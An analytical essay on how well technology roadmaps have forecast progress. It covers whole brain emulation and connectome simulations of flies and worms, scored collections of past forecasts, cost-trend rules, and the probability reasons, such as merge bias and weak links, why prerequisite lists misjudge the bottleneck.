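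The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ calculations a second on the standard test was Frontier, an American government machine, in 2022. It cost about $600 million. Chips designed for AI have since lowered the price. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers in about 2025, cost roughly $35,000 and performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. It is much faster at the less precise matrix arithmetic that AI programs use, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second. Reaching 10¹⁸ would take

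- 12,500 chips, or about $440 million, with ordinary arithmetic
- 500 chips, or about $18 million, with matrix arithmetic.

Neurons fire irregularly, and matrix arithmetic is poorly suited to simulating that, so the higher price is probably the better guide. It is more than 400 times the planners' $1 million. At their two rates of improvement, closing that gap would take another 10 to 17 years. The 2019 date was therefore far too early, but 2042 could still be about right.

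Memory is a tighter constraint. Storing 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each takes 8,000 terabytes, and a B200 has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory. Holding the model would take about 42,000 chips, more than three times as many as the ordinary arithmetic needs. Slower memory is cheaper, but 8,000 terabytes of it would still cost tens of millions of dollars, while the planners expected that much memory to cost $1 million by 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing does. The planners had warned that communication between processors was a major bottleneck, and that memory capacity was growing faster than the speed at which processors could read it. The heat limit that stalled clock speeds made both problems worse, because computer makers had to add processors instead of speeding them up.

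Computing power is not currently the main obstacle to emulating small animals. A single graphics chip can run a simple model of an insect's entire nervous system. Teams with large clusters have run networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain, but these networks don't reproduce a real brain's wiring because nobody has a human connectome.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

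The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Any laptop can run a model of 302 simple neurons, so if the wiring determined the behaviour, someone could have emulated the worm decades ago.

A circuit of two neurons shows the difficulty of predicting activity from a wiring diagram. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and an experimenter briefly stimulates A. If both connections are strong and excite their targets, the activity can circulate indefinitely. If they are weak, it dies out. If A excites B but B inhibits A, the circuit shuts itself off after one pulse. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases, so a modeller also needs to know whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how each neuron responds to its input.

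From electron microscope images, modellers can count the synapses between two neurons and often predict which chemical they release. But the images show little of the receptors and channels that determine a neuron's response. They also miss neuromodulators, chemicals that can drift between cells and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Most of the worm's neurons respond with smooth changes in voltage rather than spikes, so a standard level 4 model describes them poorly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that signals in a living worm don't spread as one would predict from its anatomy.

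Sandberg and Bostrom knew in 2008 that researchers lacked detailed electrical recordings from the worm's tiny neurons. They were right that nothing prevented an attempt to emulate an invertebrate, but 18 years later models of the worm reproduce only particular behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as unsolved. They recommend concentrating on worms, larval zebrafish and flies, and collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals, to learn which details matter before anyone pays to emulate a mammal.

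### Flies in simulated bodies

The fruit fly is the largest adult animal for which researchers have nearly complete neural maps. One map covers about 166,700 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord), and another covers a female. With both brain and cord in one map, a modeller can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that move the legs.

Minnick and colleagues used the female map to test how much behaviour the wiring can produce without training. They built a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons and took every setting from an earlier model of the fly brain. They wrote down what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways whose role biologists already know. Seven behaved as they do in the animal, four failed, and four worked only in part or under special conditions.

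One of the partial results reflects a gap in the connectome. When something looms over a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump. In the model, the giant fibre fired correctly, but the neuron that drives the jumping muscle did not fire. In a real fly, an electrical junction also connects the two neurons, but the connectome lacks it. When the researchers added the junction by hand, the second neuron responded.

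The team next put the network in a simulated body and let 20 virtual flies search for smells in arenas with walls. The flies reached 95% of the 32 sources. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and type of its connections, the flies reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. The measured wiring contributed to the behaviour.

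The researchers still had to supply some of the missing biology. They used a fixed rule to turn the activity of the leg neurons into ready-made steps. Stimulating one steering neuron makes a real fly turn towards the side the neuron is on, but it made the simulated fly turn away. A smell activated 68% of the neurons in the simulated fly's main learning centre, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, until the team weakened one class of synapses to 15% of their original strength.

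Other groups have trained their models. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used a fly connectome as the layout of a controller for a simulated body and trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The controller learned to move the body in several ways and needed less practice than controllers with other layouts. This is evidence that a fly's wiring is useful for controlling a fly's body, but training can produce signals that no living fly uses. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites several other 2026 simulations of the whole fly nervous system.

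### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Some people have called such models brain "emulations" or "uploads". *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why these labels need care. Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two other colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring of *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. Signals from the body went into the worm network, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons went to a separate artificial neural network that controlled the legs. The team used deep reinforcement learning to train the leg-controlling network to make the body walk like a fly.

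The hybrid walked very realistically. Worms have no legs and their nervous systems evolved for wriggling, so the walking cannot be evidence that the model captured how either animal works. The trained network had learned to turn the signals it received into good leg movements. Reviewers for the journal eLife judged the evidence for this basic point solid, although they asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods.

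Realistic behaviour is a weak milestone for emulation when part of the model has been trained to produce it, because the training could produce that behaviour even if the wiring were wrong. If a model walks equally well with a fly's wiring or a worm's, its walking is no evidence that the wiring is right.

Minnick and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on this count because they did not train any part of the model to find smells, and a version with shuffled wiring did far worse. That comparison shows that the wiring matters for the task, but not whether individual neurons play the same roles as in a fly. A better test is to activate or silence a neuron in the model, then check whether doing the same in the animal has the predicted effect. Researchers did this with the earlier fly brain model, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming.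 The field does not yet have the standard tests that Zanichelli and colleagues want, which would combine neural activity, behaviour and such interventions.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested testing an emulation by teaching an insect or snail something, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation had kept the learned response. The worm–fly hybrid would fail this test because a worm's wiring could not contain a particular fly's memory. No published emulation has passed the test.

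### A later forecast of 2064

According to the 2008 roadmap, human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 models are detailed enough. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gave a median date of 2064.

Sandberg's model assumes that emulation arrives when the last of three prerequisites does:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience).

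Sandberg drew random dates for each prerequisite 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived at all, it arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. In another 20% of runs, computers never became powerful enough. The model also assumes that someone can eventually turn a scan into a working emulation. The median date of 2064 therefore applies only if emulation succeeds, and Sandberg warned that many of the inputs were personal guesses.

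The model also estimates which prerequisite will arrive last. Hardware came last in 56% of successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%. The most likely bottleneck had changed, even though the median date moved by only five years, to 2059.

Experts still disagree about what is delaying emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts who did not expect it soon, and lists scanning, computing resources and hardware as the constraints. The fly and worm experiments suggest instead that, at least for small animals, the constraint is limited knowledge of how neurons behave.

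### How the 2008 roadmap scores

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, so none of the listed capabilities has been shown to be necessary or unnecessary. The planners' main oversight was giving recording from living brains only a supporting role. It now looks like a central requirement, at least until someone learns to infer a neuron's behaviour from preserved tissue.

The roadmap identified the bottleneck correctly in its body but less accurately in its conclusion. The difficulty of interpreting images held back brain mapping, and the difficulty of inferring function from scans still holds back the emulation of small animals. Computing power is not currently the limit, but it could become one for human brains, particularly if they need emulation at level 5 or 6. Researchers would first have to know what to compute.

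The roadmap's optimistic dates for computing were too early, and its cautious ones could still prove correct. The planners based their dates on the price of computers and not on a research budget, so the dates are of little use for judging how fast the science would move. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

The planners' guess about who would pay was fairly accurate. Commercial demand produced the processors, while the work that mattered mainly to emulation moved more slowly. They had expected science budgets and niche markets to support automated tracing, but it also benefited from AI methods that researchers had developed for other purposes.

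The planners deserve the most credit for following Szabo's advice. In 2008 they asked whether a scan can reveal function and what level of detail is enough, and they described experiments that could help answer both questions. Researchers are now running such experiments on flies. For someone deciding what to fund, the roadmap's list of uncertainties was a better guide than its conclusion.

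## What do larger collections of past forecasts show?

Several researchers have scored collections much larger than these four cases, and most found that between a third and a half of long-range technology forecasts came true. Forecasts about computing and communications came true more often. The researchers checked whether or when a technology arrived, but none tested whether the forecasters had picked the right bottleneck, so the results don't measure how often lists of prerequisites are right.

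### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

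The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but Albright reports that no other field, including health, materials, defence and aerospace, did better than 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computing because it was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

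Vague wording made some items hard to judge. The panel largely agreed about satellites broadcasting directly to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The futurist Andy Hines later rescored the same list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close, so counting near misses would put the success rate at about three quarters.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser reads that figure as the share they expected to come true and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

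### Military technology in 2020

The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior US Army technologists judged the forecasts in their own fields. They counted a forecast as entirely true if a matching system anywhere in the world had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit.

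The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications again did best, averaging 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Several choices made a high score easier to get. A technology only had to exist, not be widely used, and the researchers had dropped forecasts that were too vague to assess. Their list also contained opposing forecasts. One writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected none on ground or air platforms, so one of them was likely to be right. The score also doesn't account for important technologies that the forecasters missed, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge is a serious limitation.

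They compare their result with a small study of mental health care. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, compared with the average of nine expected from tossing a coin.

### Scoring the dates

Forecasts do worse when the date counts too. A team working for the US Defense Department checked about 300 technology forecasts and counted one as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

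*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of these forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a statistically significant effect. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. This suggests that planners could ask experts what a technology needs and use measured trends, where they exist, to estimate the dates.

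The same group then enlarged its collection. It extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Numerical methods and shorter-term forecasts again did better.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Analysts checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects from technology to population. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. This time, how far ahead a forecast was made had no clear effect on its success. The rule allows a 30-year forecast an 18-year window but a ten-year forecast only a six-year one, so similar success rates do not show that longer-term forecasts were as precise as shorter-term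 ones.

Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the research institute RAND. Success among the trend forecasts ranged from 68% in a NASA study to 20% in a United Nations study of agriculture. The gap may therefore be due as much to the choice of documents as to the forecasting methods.

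Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't support this, because it checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts scored below 21%, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds its model of a random guess unconvincing.

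### Circuit-board roadmaps from 1994 to 2017

iNEMI, a consortium of about 90 electronics manufacturers, suppliers and other organisations, publishes roadmaps for assembling circuit boards, much like the chip makers' roadmaps. Balch (2019) compared the 1994, 2002, 2007, 2013 and 2017 editions in *Comparing Past Board Assembly iNEMI Roadmaps to Technology Outcomes*, a student project at Dartmouth College.

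The cost forecasts were close. Even the 1994 forecast for 15 years ahead was within 0.05 cents per connection of the actual cost. The planners also predicted fairly well how long a new product would take to go from prototype to production.

They did worse at predicting how densely manufacturers could pack components. In 2007 they expected the connections on components for portable devices to be 0.3 millimetres apart by 2011. In 2013 they expected this by 2015, and in 2017 by 2019. They also expected at least 90% of one kind of soldering chemical to be free of halogens, but the starting figure in the 2013 edition was 10%.

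Balch had no separate record of outcomes and compared each edition mainly with later ones. If the planners repeated a mistaken figure from one edition to the next, Balch could have missed it.

The study also followed some of the industry's priorities. In both 2013 and 2017, the planners listed removing counterfeit parts from the supply chain as a task for the next one to three years. Better use of computer modelling also stayed in the medium-term group. These were goals for improving the industry, and the study does not show whether failing to meet them delayed anything.

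### Two rules for extending a trend

The simplest alternative to a list of required breakthroughs is to assume that a product's cost will keep falling as it has in the past. In the general form of Moore's law, which extends Gordon Moore's observation about chips to other products, cost falls by the same percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

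Solar panels show the difference. According to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Moore's law then gives a 2023 price of

0.82 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ $0.29 per watt.

For Wright's law, suppose that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production doubles five times in those ten years, the price in 2023 is

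0.82 × 0.8⁵ ≈ $0.27 per watt.

If it doubles only twice, the price is $0.82 × 0.8² ≈ $0.52. By the end of 2023 most buyers outside the United States were paying less than $0.20, so both rules would have been somewhat too cautious.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested such rules on 62 products, from beer to transistors. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two give similar forecasts because production usually grows by a fairly steady percentage each year, so time and experience increase together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules also usually err in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

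These rules also allow forecasters to estimate how wrong they may be. Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on 53 technologies and treated each year's departure from the trend as a random shock whose effect lasts. Over several years the shocks partly cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. If a typical shock is 15%, the typical error after ten years is about

15% × √10 ≈ 47%

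on a logarithmic scale, which means a price about 1.6 times too high or too low. Uncertainty about the trend itself adds to this. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level at about 5%. By contrast, they note that for decades forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### Trends compared with lists

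Nobody appears to have tested trend rules and lists of prerequisites on the same large set of questions, but two of the earlier cases allow a rough comparison. In one, chip planners' forecasts of clock speed were far too high, but still closer to the actual speeds than extending the past trend would have been.

In genomics the list did much better. The estimated cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $50 million in 2003 to $14 million in 2006. Another three years at that rate would have brought it to

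14 × 14 / 50 ≈ $3.9 million.

The actual figure was below $100,000, the target officials had set in 2004 when they called for a new method. The target was more than a forecast, because officials had also paid researchers to reach it.

Trend rules also need a product with a price history, which fusion power plants and brain emulations lack. Even when a product has one, the trend for one part may not apply to the whole product. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. In the United States it cost roughly 13 cents, largely because installation and other costs had fallen more slowly than the price of panels.

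Ignoring an existing trend can make forecasts worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that MIT Technology Review had picked and judged the forecasts poor. It suggests that the editors paid too much attention to scientific advances and would have done better to watch which components were rapidly improving.

### Is this record good enough?

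In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that past futurists did tolerably well. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions that three science fiction writers had made in essays and interviews, not in their fiction. The figures below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Unclear or near miss | Correct, leaving out unclear cases |
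|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive because many of his correct predictions were far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one right out of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could settle. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but argues that a hit rate of 40–50% on interesting questions is still useful.

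The programmer Dan Luu disagrees. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his argument that a detailed check of past predictions shows the futurists' record is quite bad, and that this should make people doubt today's long-range predictions too.

Part of this dispute is about how to score the predictions. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Arb's scorers also had to guess how surprising each prediction had been at the time. Lenient scoring can change the result a great deal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his 1999 forecasts about 2009 were correct, while outside assessors found about as many false as true. Scorers can also be too strict. In 1949 Heinlein predicted space travel in much less than 50 years. Arb marked this wrong, although Yuri Gagarin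 orbited the Earth in 1961, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected.

Karnofsky reasonably concludes that forecasters have often foreseen technologies decades ahead, but admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. The evidence is too weak to justify relying on a particular date. Being right half the time may be enough for a funder choosing among many projects, but not for someone who takes precautions only when one predicted event occurs.

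### The missing test of bottlenecks

Albright's panel, like Kott and Perconti's judges, scored whether technologies had arrived by a deadline. Arb mostly scored whether predictions had come true at all. Fye et al. and Mullins scored events and their dates, while Nagy et al. and Farmer and Lafond scored costs. Balch compared planned values with later ones and noted which priorities remained. None of them examined which unfinished task was holding up the rest.

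Two of the studies removed the information such a test would need. Some of the military forecasters wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research on something else made enough progress. Kott and Perconti deleted the condition and scored only whether the technology arrived. Mullins's rules excluded forecasts about cause and effect.

The military study's average score of 76% can be used to estimate roughly how often a whole list will be correct. If each of five items has a 76% chance of being correct and mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.76⁵, or about 25%.

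## When and why do lists of prerequisites pick the wrong bottleneck?

The planners in all four fields were better at listing what a goal needed than at saying which item would delay it. Even a planner who lists every item correctly and estimates every date fairly will often pick the wrong bottleneck, because several items may be due at about the same time and work on one can leave another as the slowest.

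| Question | Semiconductors | Fusion | Genomics | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the goal need the listed items? | Mostly, though not larger wafers | No main item has yet proved unnecessary | Cheaper sequencing yes; a revolutionary method not by 2003 | Unknown |
| What held up the goal? | Heat, not the "red brick wall" | Money until the mid-2000s, then manufacturing | Probably the cost of sequencing, as the planners thought | Interpreting scans, not computing power |
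| What did people bypass? | A new light source, for a time | Perhaps the very large ignition machine | Nanopores, for the $1,000 genome | Perhaps electron microscopes |
| What did the list omit or play down? | Heat, in the clock speed forecasts | Making and assembling huge parts | The biology that medical benefits depended on | Recording from living brains |
| Were the dates right? | Too late for feature size, too early for most other items | Untested for the 1976 plan; NIF and ITER ran late | Two years too late for the sequence, far too early for medicine | Too early for computing in the optimistic case |
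| Did the money arrive? | Yes, for fewer and fewer companies | No | Nearly all of it | The plan assumed no research budget |

### The chance that a whole list is finished

A goal that needs every item on a list arrives only when the last item does, as in Sandberg's model of brain emulation.

Suppose a list has five items, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and the arrival of one does not change the odds for the others. The chance that all five arrive by then is only about one in three. The table shows how that figure changes under other assumptions.

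| Assumption | Chance of reaching the goal by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Five independent items | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
| The same, plus an independent second route with a 30% chance | 1 − (0.67 × 0.70) ≈ 0.53 |
| The five items, plus an omitted item with a 50% chance | 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16 |
| Five items that all succeed or fail together | 0.80 |

Most real lists fall somewhere between full independence and the last row. For example, let a coin toss decide whether a field gets generous funding. Each item has a 95% chance with the funding and a 65% chance without it, which still averages 80%. The chance of finishing the list is then

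(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.44.

Items that compete for the same money have the opposite effect. If the budget covers only four of the five items, and the unfunded one is chosen at random, each item still has an 80% chance of success, but the goal has no chance because it needs all five. A second route is also less useful if it depends on the same missing knowledge as the first, because the two tend to fail together.

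Most people overestimate the chance that a series of steps will all succeed. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). They suggest that people start from the chance of a single step succeeding and adjust it too little, and that this makes planners too optimistic about projects with many steps.

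Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make a goal look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters should estimate the chance of each later stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and a candidate who has already passed four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. When Trump had two stages left, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky adds that people overlook alternative routes to a goal and prefer to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

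One reader replied that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used this kind of breakdown all the time. The method is sound, but each probability has to take the earlier steps into account, and the total has to include other routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, in which listing too many alternative routes makes the total too high. If five far-fetched routes are independent and each is given a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works comes out at 41%.

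### Merge bias

Project managers met this problem in the 1950s, when the US Navy introduced a scheduling method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique). Staff give an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time for each task, and the planner averages the three and uses the averages to find the critical path.

Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, simulated such projects thousands of times with random delays. In one set of simulations, several tasks ran side by side, each taking 10 days on average with a standard deviation (typical departure from the average) of 1 day. (Van Slyke gave no unit, so I use days for illustration.) PERT would predict 10 days however many tasks there were. The simulated projects took 10.55 days on average with two tasks, 11.24 with five and 11.65 with ten, because one late task delays the whole project even if the others finish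 early.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* shows that a milestone is less likely to be met on time when more tasks lead into it, an effect usually called merge bias. If two independent tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. In early 2011, the schedule for a US Coast Guard ship had 57 tasks leading directly into one delivery milestone. Even if each task had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance. The project's managers had identified a single risk among 3,920 remaining activities.

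*Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* reports that the bias is worst when parallel paths have similar average durations and large uncertainties. It describes a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Research lists often meet both conditions. If planners expect five independent breakthroughs in 2040, each with a standard deviation of five years, the last will arrive on average in about 2046. A roadmap can therefore be six years too early even if the estimate for each item is unbiased.

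Shared tasks reduce the effect. Van Slyke simulated two chains of five tasks, each chain averaging 50 days. The project took 51.24 days when the chains had no tasks in common and 50.80 days when they shared three of their five tasks.

### Picking the last item

If five items have indistinguishable expected dates, a planner who names one as the bottleneck has a one in five chance of being right. If there is also a 30% chance that the real bottleneck is missing from the list, that chance falls to 14%. Adding doubtful items to a list carries little risk, but a planner who has to name the item that will come last cannot hedge this way.

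Even when planners expect one item to arrive clearly later than the others, it is often not the bottleneck. If they expect four items in 2040 and the fifth in 2045, again with a standard deviation of five years, the fifth will arrive last only about half the time.

Van Slyke therefore objected to the idea that a project has one critical path. He proposed giving each task a "criticality index", the probability that it will be on the longest path. In one simulated project, the path that PERT identified as critical was the longest only 27% of the time. A task that PERT had left off the critical path was on the longest path 72% of the time, because several later tasks depended on it and any of them could run late. Sandberg's model makes the same kind of calculation, and the item most likely to be finished last changed depending on which computer prices were used.

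### Ways around an obstacle

Planners usually judge an obstacle by the equipment they know. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether a gas turbine could power an aircraft and concluded that such an engine would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly more than one pound for existing engines. Within a year, British engineers were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower (Rosenberg, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*).

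The same can happen when the obstacle is a law of physics. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives the example of the diffraction limit, which is the size of the smallest spot a lens can make. For the 193-nanometre light used in chip factories, it is about 69 nanometres, which should have ruled out printing 65-nanometre features. But the limit applies only to a single spot of light, and engineers were able to use the same light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations. They lit the pattern at an angle and used computers to distort it in advance so that the blurred image came out right.

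Existing methods also improve while their possible replacements are still being developed. Rosenberg cites surveys that found American companies spent about 80% of their research money on improving products they already had. Planners who compare a future technology with today's version of the old one therefore tend to list the new one as a prerequisite too early, as the chip planners did with EUV.

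### Effort follows the list

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argues that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, namely those that somebody has formulated and pursued. Naming a bottleneck can attract money and researchers to it, so it may be solved early, leaving something else as the last bottleneck.

Naming a bottleneck can make it much less likely to be the last item finished. If planners expect five items in 2040, each with a standard deviation of five years, each has a 20% chance of being last. If the planners name one as the bottleneck and the extra effort brings it forward by five years, its chance of being last falls to about 5%. Someone scoring the roadmap would then usually find that the planners had named the wrong bottleneck, even though their warning had worked. SEMATECH's spending on design and packaging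 after the 1992 roadmap may be an example.

Solving one problem often exposes the next. In 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor and his colleagues showed a new tool steel that could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a maximum of about 20. Factories could not use the extra speed because their machine tools could not stand the strain, and manufacturers had to redesign nearly every part of those machines. In the eighteenth century the flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep up. Better spinning machines then made weaving the bottleneck until the power loom.

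Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. One well-known model is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an unlimited supply of it would make Americans only about 2% richer.

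Jones also notes that weak links may make some dangers arrive sooner, because someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one link. If five components each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 23%.

### Items that nobody pays for

A prerequisite develops slowly when only the final goal requires it and that goal is still far off, as with equipment for handling whole brains or fusion's neutron source. A list that shows only technical difficulty leaves this out, so readers may not expect an easy item with no buyer to arrive later than a hard one with a market.

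Spencer and Seidel report that after the 1991 workshop on bringing forward a generation of chips, the industry broadly agreed that the technology could move faster but questioned whether it would be worth the cost.

A technology's usefulness can also depend on another technology that its owners have not thought about. Rosenberg tells how patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. The laser was of little use to telephone companies until they had optical fibre. The best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once in 1966, and the first fibre cable carried 40,000 in 1988.

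### Knowledge that money cannot hurry

Hiring more people can speed up a known task, within limits, but extra money helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Three four-year experiments that must run in sequence take 12 years, whether one laboratory works on the problem or ten. The additional laboratories can try different ideas in parallel, which improves the odds of success but does not shorten the sequence. NIF spent a decade on such a sequence, making capsules smoother and adjusting laser beams.

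Planners are also likely to underestimate an item's difficulty when nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. A 2004 American roadmap for quantum computing forecast machines with 50 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. IBM announced one in 2017. Markov attributes the optimism to planners who assumed solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them and overlooked important limits. The medical forecasts of 1999 had a similar gap between knowing a gene's sequence and knowing what to do about it.

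### Parts that do not fit and milestones that mislead

Roadmaps usually list components and leave out the connections between them. Five parts can form ten pairs, and 20 parts can form 190. If each of ten pairs has a 95% chance of working together, all ten work only about 60% of the time, even when each part is perfect on its own. The most expensive example among the four cases is ITER, where workers could not weld the vessel sectors together as planned.

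A milestone can also be met without the ability it stands for. Suppose there is an even chance that a model of a fly's brain is accurate, and that an accurate model would walk realistically 90% of the time. If an inaccurate model would do so only 10% of the time, realistic walking raises the chance that the model is accurate to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

Now suppose that the researchers trained the model to walk, so that even an inaccurate one succeeds 40% of the time. The same result then raises the chance only to

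0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) ≈ 69%.

Such training can succeed even with the wrong animal's brain, as when a worm's wiring was trained to make a fly's body walk. In general, the harder people work towards a milestone for its own sake, the weaker the evidence it provides of the underlying ability.

### Would money and mature science explain the differences?

A simpler explanation of the four cases is that lists work when a field has enough money and well-understood science, and fail otherwise. This broadly fits, since chip makers and genome scientists had both and their lists did best, while fusion and emulation lacked both.

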